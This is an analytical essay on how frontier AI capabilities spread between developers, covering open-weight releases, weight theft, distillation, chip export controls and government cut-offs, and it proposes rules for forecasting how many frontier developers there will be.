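The drawings could have been used to build one bomb or a hundred, but each bomb needs its own fissile material. Stealing this material leaves the owner with less, and inspectors can detect the loss by measuring what remains.

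### Copying a model in minutes

A trained AI model is a file, and whoever copies it leaves the original intact. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights took up one byte (eight bits), the file would be 2.8 terabytes, and a line that carries ten gigabits a second would move it in

(2.8 × 10¹² × 8) / 10¹⁰ = 2,240 seconds ≈ 37 minutes.

The real Kimi K3 file is smaller. According to Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K3*, the company released the model in MXFP4, a format that uses four bits for each weight plus a scaling factor shared by each block of 32 weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight. A ten-gigabit line would move it in 21 minutes, and a one-gigabit line in about three and a half hours. Real downloads take longer, since few connections run at full speed throughout.

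Capability also spreads in slower ways that do not involve the file. The times in the table are rough.

| Channel | What the follower gets | Time | Main cost to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | The complete model | Minutes to hours | Chips to run it |
| Theft of weights | The complete model | Minutes to hours, once the thief has access | Getting access |
| Distillation | Some of the model's skills | Probably months | The stronger model's answers, and further training |
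| Published methods | Ideas and techniques | Months | Experiments and a full training run |
| Staff who change employer | Know-how, including what nobody wrote down | Months | Salaries and a full training run |

### Releasing or losing the weights

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after announcing the model. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot also released a detailed technical report and three of the tools it uses for training. Other developers therefore received the model and much of the method used to build it at the same time.

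Moonshot can attach legal conditions to a release. Its licence for the earlier K2 required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. But a licence can't prevent people from running or changing the file. For example, a group called QuantTrio has published *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of K3 that stores most of the weights in 2.5 bits each and fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. If Moonshot deleted K3 from its page, it could not delete this version or the copies other people have downloaded.

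Someone who stole the weights of a closed model would get the same thing as someone who downloads an open one, except for the documentation. The owner would still have its copy and might not notice the theft. Weights can also leak after a limited release. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly.

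Developers can slow a theft by capping the rate at which data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At one gigabyte a day, a file the size of K3 would take more than four years to extract. A cap this strict is hard to apply to computers that also send answers to millions of customers. A stolen model would also become outdated, because the thief would get none of the developer's later improvements.

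### What distillation passes on

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer asks it many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. The original 2015 method was more exact because the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible output. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that companies selling access to closed models do not reveal enough information for this, so a rival has to learn from the text alone.

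The text needed to copy a model's capabilities is cheap. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects estimates that these exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $2 million to $6 million, far less than a frontier training run. Much smaller collections can also be useful. Ho (2026) estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model.

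How much ability a student model gains depends on its size and on the kind of ability. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Ho compares the results on MATH and AIME, which contain competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each.

| Model | Weights active at a time | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
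| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The student with 7 billion weights scored less than five points below R1 on MATH but more than 22 points below it on GPQA. The smallest student barely exceeded the 25 per cent expected from guessing on GPQA. A likely reason is that a model can learn how to work through problems from a fairly small set of worked examples, but science questions also require many facts. The examples cover only some of those facts, and a small model has less room to store them. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Ho treats as distilled from larger ones, also tend to do worse on knowledge-heavy tasks. The table does not isolate the effect of distillation,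 though, because the Qwen models could already do some mathematics and science before they were trained on R1's answers.

Other abilities are hard to distil because a model has to practise them. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and has helped to build the open Olmo models, explains in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that developers use a teacher's answers mainly at an early stage, to give a model its first examples of how to reason or behave in a new field. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and learns from the ones it gets right. The model has to make these attempts itself, and they take up most of the computing power at this stage, so a follower still needs suitable tasks, a way to grade the results and plenty of chips.

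Distillation therefore helps most in a field that is new to the follower. Lambert's example is CritPt, a set of physics research problems on which American models are well ahead. In Moonshot's own results, K3 scored 23.4 per cent on CritPt and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3, although the two were almost level on a test of command-line work. Distillation can fail even with good examples. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model makes the student worse, and the strongest model is not always the best teacher.

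Developers can also make distillation harder by hiding part of a model's output. Lambert thinks it would be very hard to train on a reasoning model's answers without its intermediate steps. OpenAI does not show these steps by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using tricks to extract these steps from OpenAI's models.

Ho tried to estimate the total benefit of distillation, drawing partly on Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on its benefit in this case. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further, but not far enough to make up for having a tenth as much as the leader.

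### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests over many accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection, and Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

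The Chinese government rejected the accusation the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

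There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

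Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay on the blog beren.io, argues that answers from frontier models give a new reasoning model a useful start but are far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Lambert thinks the effect of such answers is shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability.

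Anthropic's February figures allow a rough test of the official's claim. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. If distilling Claude were the main cause of success, MiniMax should be ahead of the other two, but scaling01 counts DeepSeek and Moonshot among China's four leading laboratories and leaves MiniMax out. The test is weak because it covers only one American company's models and the accounts that Anthropic detected. DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models, as the September advisory lists five versions of ChatGPT among DeepSeek's sources.

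The agencies allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train K2 and K3, but the dates cast doubt on Fable 5's role. It came out eleven months after K2, so it cannot have contributed to the original K2. It came out only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and Lambert thinks it probably had no effect on that model either. Moonshot may well have collected answers from Fable 5, as the agencies say, but too late to make much use of them for K3.

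scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation from the point at which Chinese models began to improve faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, between August and October 2025. But scaling01 does not consider this a good estimate and lists several other possible reasons for the faster progress.

Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers time and money, but nobody has published evidence that it was the main reason they caught up. The advisory is better evidence of how many answers they collected than of how useful those answers were. Anthropic and both governments have an interest in the result, and the sceptics are not fully independent of one another, since Ho draws on Lambert's work.

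A long interruption in access to American models would be a better test. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent laboratories most because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own.

Some American officials also think distillation limits how far China can advance. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that copiers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that because Chinese companies distil American models "they can never get ahead of us". Kratsios's claim fits the test results above, but Bessent's is too strong, because a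 distilled model can surpass the model it learned from if its developer adds enough of its own training. Interconnects notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus model, even though Sonnet had probably learned much from Opus.

### Methods and people

Followers can also copy how a model works and train their own version. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses, very speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much.

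Cloutier and colleagues think this produces a cycle. A leading company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap until the next advance. On this view, the present lag predicts next year's poorly unless the forecaster knows where the field is in the cycle.

Copying a method is much slower than copying a file. The follower has to find out which parts matter and then carry out a training run, which might take three months in Ho's example. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still have to do research even when they know what the leaders have done. The leaders can also copy. DeepSeek has published several techniques for saving compute, and a method that helps every company equally doesn't change the gap between them.

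New staff bring skills that papers leave out, and in AI they can change employer quickly, as they did during Meta's recovery. But followers can lose staff to the leaders too, and the leaders pay more. According to Ho, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Followers gain some people from the leaders, as Mistral has from OpenAI, but they probably lose more of their best researchers than they gain.

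### From the frontier to a home computer

A capability can spread to many more people once it no longer needs a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), the latest estimate of how long that takes, found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run open models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

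In late July 2025, for example, Alibaba released a Qwen model with about 30 billion weights that scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 when it came out less than eight months before. The Qwen model was still four points behind o1 on GPQA, however. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so small models may take longer to catch up in everyday use.

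If the delay is still the same, a good home computer in December 2026 can run a model that matches the best ones from between December 2025 and June 2026. The delay may have grown, since the estimate is more than a year old and the largest models have become much bigger. Kimi K3's file is nearly fifty times as large as the memory of the graphics card Epoch AI considered, so home users have to wait for someone to make a much smaller model with similar abilities. The results for the smaller models trained on R1's outputs suggest that home users will get mathematical ability sooner than broad knowledge.

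People without suitable hardware can pay a company to run a model for them, and this too has become cheap. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or more than threefold a year. Even advanced tasks can cost little. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that, for about $1,000 per release, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes.

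### Which channels can owners close?

A developer can choose whether to publish its weights, but it can't take them back afterward. Alibaba has become more selective about which weights it publishes. The data in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) list Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Meta has moved in the same direction. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but Meta's Muse Spark is closed. The company reportedly plans to release open versions eventually. Baidu moved toward openness, releasing the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1.

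One company's decision to stop publishing its weights matters little while a rival keeps publishing models that are just as good. Qwen 3.6 Plus scores 149.1 on Epoch AI's index. Three weeks after its release, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. The quality of the models anyone can download depends on the best developer that still publishes, so new near-frontier open models would stop appearing only if all the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing. Models already published would remain available but would fall further behind the frontier.

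Owners can restrict distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding reasoning steps, or offering their best model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Interconnects considers a complete block almost impossible as long as companies sell access to their models, and expects no leading company to give up that business soon. A company could use its best model only inside its own products, but it would lose customers and the products' answers would still be visible.

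Methods and staff are harder to control. American companies now publish much less about how they train their models, but competitors can still learn from a new product what is possible. Several of the leading companies are in California, where the law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Companies can pay people to stay and limit how many employees know each secret, but these measures slow the spread of knowledge more than they prevent it.

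### Where nuclear history is too slow a guide

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, Britain seven years after, France fifteen and China nineteen. A forecaster who applied these intervals to AI would be most wrong about who can run a copy of someone else's model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable chips can obtain the model within hours, and there is no fixed limit on the number of copies.

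Forecasts based on nuclear experience also underestimate how quickly followers can train a model that matches an earlier frontier. Since mid-2024, Chinese developers have usually been less than a year behind the frontier. Distillation, published methods and experienced staff all shorten the delay, but only for organisations that can do a large training run themselves. The national programmes that lag far behind had access to the same open models and papers.

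Copying helps a company much less if it wants to train one of the best models in the world, because the leaders keep improving while it learns from their last model. New companies can still join the leaders quickly, as xAI did, but its rapid purchase of chips is weak evidence of how soon a developer without comparable resources could catch up.

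## What does a copied model not provide?

Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the finished weights, but not the training data, the results of failed experiments or the staff who know why the successful ones worked. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay warns in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that users of an open-weight model might not know what is in it, because the developer can keep the data and development history private.

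A copy can still help a company build its own models. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and that the American startup Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Both companies had their own engineers and chips. The table compares having a copy with buying access and with training frontier models.

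| | Bought access | A copy of Kimi K3 | Training frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | None | 8 to 32 for one running copy, thousands for a large service | About 100,000 |
| How the model improves | The supplier updates it | The holder adapts it or waits for a new release | The developer trains the next one |
| What a foreign government can cut off | The model itself, within hours | The supply of more chips | The supply of more chips |

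### The chips that run a copy

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips. Nvidia's B200 chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, so a 2.8-terabyte model needs

2,800 / 192 ≈ 14.6,

or at least 15 chips. Fifteen chips would have only 80 gigabytes left over, and the model also needs working space for every conversation it is handling.

K3's published file is 1.56 terabytes, so nine B200s could hold the weights, but operators use whole servers, which usually have eight chips each. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) lists a requirement of at least 16 B200s, or a single server with eight of the newer B300s, where K3 barely fits. Nvidia's deployment guide uses 32 of the older H200s for one copy.

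In late November 2026, a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, eight cost about $58 an hour, or $500,000 a year, which many companies and almost any government could afford.

Serving the public takes far more chips. Lambda, a company that rents out chips, tested K3 on 16 B200s with 32 simultaneous requests, each with 8,192 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. The chips generated 298 tokens a second in total, or about nine per user, and users waited more than nine seconds for an answer to begin. At that rate, the 16 chips produce about 26 million tokens a day. Giving a million users ten such answers each per day would require 20 billion tokens a day, which would take about 12,700 chips even if demand were constant.

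Larger installations use chips more efficiently, and Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on groups of at least 64. At Moonshot's prices of up to $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the work in Lambda's test would earn about $29 an hour, or $1.81 per chip. That is a quarter of the rental price of a B300. B200s are older and probably cheaper, but they are unlikely to be four times cheaper. Unless Moonshot sells at a loss, it must get much more out of each chip than Lambda did, and a million users might need a few thousand chips rather than 12,700. A small operator would probably save money by buying answers from Moonshot instead of running K3 itself.

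An AI agent needs more chip time than a person using the model, because the agent may work for hours without a break while the person spends much of the time reading. At Lambda's rate, 10,000 agents working around the clock would need 5,000 chips. An operator can also run fewer agents at a higher speed. With 16 GB300 chips, vLLM generated 118 tokens a second for a single user. Adding a small model that predicts several tokens ahead for K3 to check raised the speed to 370 tokens a second.

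Moonshot itself ran short of chips when it launched K3. TechNode (2026) reports that demand in the first 48 hours brought the company's computers close to their limit, and it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. A week later, Moonshot published the weights, which let other companies serve K3 on their own chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that a shortage of computing power makes publishing weights more attractive to Chinese developers.

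### Why a copy ages

The weights on a user's computer stay the same while other developers release better models. K3 was about five months behind the frontier when Moonshot announced it in July 2026. Someone still using the same file in July 2027 will have a model about 17 months behind. Moonshot has already released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

How much it matters that a copied model becomes outdated depends on the job. The delivery company DoorDash gives what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, and the model will do that work as well next year as it does now. An old model is a bigger handicap against opponents who have newer ones. For example, a company that uses K3 to find flaws in its own software may face attackers whose newer models find flaws K3 missed.

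### Cheaper training and richer leaders

Holders of an old copy can often replace it with a better one, partly because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this need not bring followers any closer to the leaders. They express a model's performance *p* as

*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)),

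where *i* is the money spent on training compute, *h* converts money into operations, and *a* converts operations into performance. Better chips improve *h* and better algorithms improve *a*.

Any such improvement has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys a better model, which lets the biggest spenders reach capabilities that nobody had before. Tucker and colleagues had already made this distinction for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

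A rough calculation shows what the two effects imply for the lag. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. They also cite a finding that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. If the compute needed for language models halves every eight months, a dollar spent on training goes 2^0.5 × 2^1.5 = 4 times as far each year. Suppose that a follower always spends a tenth as much as the leader and that neither budget changes. The follower will match the leader's present model after

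ln(10) / ln(4) ≈ 1.7 years,

but by then the leader will be 1.7 years further on.

Spending on frontier training runs has recently grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. If both developers' budgets grow at that rate, their effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3.5 = 14 a year, and the lag is ln(10) / ln(14) ≈ 0.87 years, or about ten months. If the follower's budget stops growing while the leader's continues, the lag starts at ten months and lengthens by almost six months every year.

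Copying can shorten the lag. If distillation and published methods let the follower get three times as much from its compute, the ten-month lag falls to between five and six months. This is close to several measured lags for Chinese developers, although the tenfold difference in spending behind the estimate is only an assumption.

Events since 2023 fit both effects. Good home computers can run models that match the best models from at most a year earlier, while American companies with far more chips still make the best models. It is less clear whether the leaders' advantage is growing. Pilz and colleagues expected it to, because leaders raise their spending faster and keep their best algorithms secret, but Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier.

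Moonshot AI's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026 that the company could not simply add more compute, so it concentrated on research and efficiency. The company says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training compute as K2, which came out a year earlier. That gain is no faster than the general trend, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months, equivalent to a 2.5- to 2.8-fold gain per year.

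Developers that publish their work also get free help from outsiders. Moonshot released the code for one of K3's new components, and the engineer Shikhar Mishra made it run faster on Nvidia's H100 chips. The vLLM team tested the improvement within a day and added it to their program. Secretive companies give up this help, which partly offsets the advantage Pilz and colleagues expected from secrecy.

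Another prediction of the 2023 paper is that followers should catch up most easily on tasks with little room left to improve. In Moonshot AI's results, K3, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all score between 92 and 95 per cent on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, Fable 5 scores 53 per cent without tools, compared with 44 for K3 and 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who looked only at GPQA would conclude that K3 had caught up with Fable 5.

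### Controls on chips

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to fissile material, since a follower cannot copy them from a file and few companies can make them. Unlike fissile material, chips can be used over the internet. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap by stopping companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre if they know the data centre will give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues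 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of the faster B200s. Linked data centres count as one. A Chinese company could still rent abroad the 16 or 64 chips it needs to run K3, but not the thousands it would need to train a successor or serve the public. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

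The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt.

People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If each new model is still five months behind at release, yearly releases would raise the average lag of Moonshot's newest model from eight months to 11. Anyone who relies on Moonshot's open models would also wait longer for a new one.

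Moonshot may also find it harder to stay within five months of the frontier. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reports that the company plans to make Kimi K4 significantly larger than K3 and needs more Nvidia chips to train it. But the forecast of yearly releases comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access, which has not happened. The US government could grant some licences, and Moonshot could find other chips.

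Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November, but it is behind schedule. One of The Business Times' sources said that American companies' defences against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Z.ai is still improving its models, though. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights but, according to the company, performs like models three or four times as large.

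Members of Congress have proposed further controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location, so that officials could detect smuggling. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit legal power over remote use. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule came amid predictions of intense congressional oversight of the government's chip policy.

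### Access that a government can cut off

Customers can quickly lose access to a model that runs on its developer's computers. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026 and switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within hours. According to DW, the order covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. It had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

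Anthropic reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously and that no alternative was ready. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

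Companies running an open-weight model on their own servers could keep using it. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes Chinese models as an alternative source that US export controls cannot reach. It says they reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

The holder of a copied model can keep using it, but has no guarantee of getting the next one. Matthias Hein, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, warned in The Decoder that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open weights, and said Europe needs several developers of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that European developers could compete with models like Fable 5, and would rather secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments and backed by credible trade threats. The United States would lose more by cutting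 off access under such contracts, but it could still do so.

*Between outrage and political pressure* reports that the June order rested on a January 2025 export classification for model weights. The November rule abolished that classification while tightening the controls on chips. If that is correct, the government would need different legal grounds to repeat the order, though it may well find them.

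### Models that do AI research

Followers often lack experienced researchers as well as chips. A downloaded model that can do AI research could supply some of that expertise, and K3 already does some of this work. Moonshot AI says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on a chip.

Moonshot also compared how well several models could improve kernels, giving each up to 24 hours on four tasks. K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows Moonshot's results on two other tests of AI research.

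| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench (improving a model by training it further) | 36.6 | 41.4 | 34.6 |
| MLS-Bench-Lite (machine-learning research) | 48.3 | 49.9 | 46.2 |

Judging by these tests, anyone with enough chips to run K3 can have an assistant about as good at AI research as the best public American models of July 2026. But Moonshot chose and ran the tests itself, and some of Fable 5's answers may have come from a weaker fallback model.

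The opposite view is that research done by AI will help the leaders more. Pilz and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the largest developers could run more automated researchers, and more capable ones, which would increase their advantage. An opinion piece from the Belgian university VUB argues that Europe cannot build a model that competes at the top, mainly because the best models help improve themselves.

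The leaders have better models than their competitors can download. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the public knew about it. The difference in chips may matter more, because automated researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas. At the rate in Lambda's test, a follower with 1,000 chips could use half of them to run 1,000 agents and the other half for experiments. A leader with 100,000 chips could run a hundred times as many agents and use a hundred times as many chips for experiments. It could try far more ideas, but it would not make a hundred times as much progress, because many of the agents would pursue similar ones.

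Faster research could also make the lag misleading. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and the follower is six months, or seven points, behind. If faster research doubles both rates, the gap is still seven points but the lag falls to three months. If only the leader's rate doubles, the gap triples to 21 points after a year, while the lag grows by just half, to nine months.

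So far there is little sign that automated research has helped the leaders widen their lead. In July, K3 was slightly closer to the frontier than expected from the earlier trend for Chinese models, and the reported reasons for Z.ai's later delay are chips and distillation. But this evidence comes from a period when people still did much of the research.

Both views could be right for different followers. A rich company or government with plenty of chips and few experts has the most to gain from a model that can do research. Moonshot already has good researchers and too few chips, so automated researchers would help it less unless they found ways to train models with much less compute.

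## How should the number of frontier AI developers be forecast?

Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that AI differs too much from nuclear technology for nuclear history to guide AI policy. Their objections also matter to forecasters because they affect what a forecast should count.

### The case against the comparison

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, while the geopolitical importance of nuclear technology comes mostly from one weapon, and that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. In their view the non-proliferation system is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them. Chips come closest to being such an input, but smugglers have taken them to China, and Chinese companies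 may eventually make equally good ones. Horowitz and Kahn add that acquiring even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent and know-how behind AI. They also see no line between civil and military AI. A power reactor can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, but a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

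Some of these contrasts are too sharp. Robichaud notes in Asterisk that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states run their own enrichment and reprocessing plants for peaceful purposes, so a state can comply with the treaty and still be very close to a weapon. The critics also disagree about chips. Klyman and Piliero call the need for scarce physical inputs the one fortunate similarity between the two technologies. The disagreement matters little in practice, because Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can buy time. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage, in which case AI would have a threshold much more like the nuclear one.

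### What forecasters can borrow

Hatz replies that many uses of the comparison do not require the technologies to be alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, which help analysts specify how rivalry over AI differs. It also offers examples of what to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss seriously. Hatz argues that differences can also be useful, citing the debate over an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Software would be much harder to monitor than uranium, so some researchers proposed monitoring chips instead.

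This defence works better for policy than for forecasting. A difference between nuclear weapons and AI can show that a policy would fail, but it is not enough to estimate how many developers there will be. The share of nuclear candidates that succeeded and the years they took are poor guides to AI, for the reasons the critics give.

Lessons about how people forecast are easier to transfer, because they depend on the forecasters' tasks being similar. In both fields, outsiders have to judge from incomplete evidence who wants to compete, who can get the inputs and who can run the project. People who mistook ability for intention misjudged Canada because it had a nuclear industry, and forecasters could make the same mistake about Microsoft because it has chips, even though reactors and chips have little in common.

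Given the critics' objections, a forecast should count companies as well as countries, but only those within a stated lag of the leader, and should exclude any that merely run or adapt someone else's model.

### A question with a definite answer

Two questions on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, show how much depends on the definition. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) drew a forecast of 83 per cent and resolved as "yes" in May 2024. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) drew a forecast of 85 per cent and resolved as "yes" in September 2023.

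If both questions used the same definition, some non-democracy other than China had a frontier laboratory in 2023. No non-democracy other than China has a developer near the frontier in late 2026, so either the definition was broad or that laboratory has since fallen far behind. If only the top model on Epoch AI's index counted, the answer for China would still be "no".

A good forecasting question should pass the clairvoyance test described in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which means that someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) comes close. The question is whether a US or non-US organisation will publish a model trained with at least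 10^27 FLOP by 31 May 2027. To resolve it, the organisers will rely on the developer's own statement, then Epoch AI's estimate, then experts. They will cancel the question if a model published before it opened turns out to have passed the threshold.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warns that even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if the necessary information is secret, unreliable or no longer collected. Leading AI developers rarely disclose their training compute, so a forecast based on it would be hard to check. Test scores are easier to check because outsiders can test any model they can use.

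A question about the number of frontier developers could therefore use the following rules.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Actor | An organisation that trained the model itself from scratch, with companies under one owner counted once |
| Measure | The model's central estimate on Epoch AI's capabilities index |
| Lag | At least as high as the best public model of six months before its release |
| Date | Released between 1 July and 31 December 2028 |
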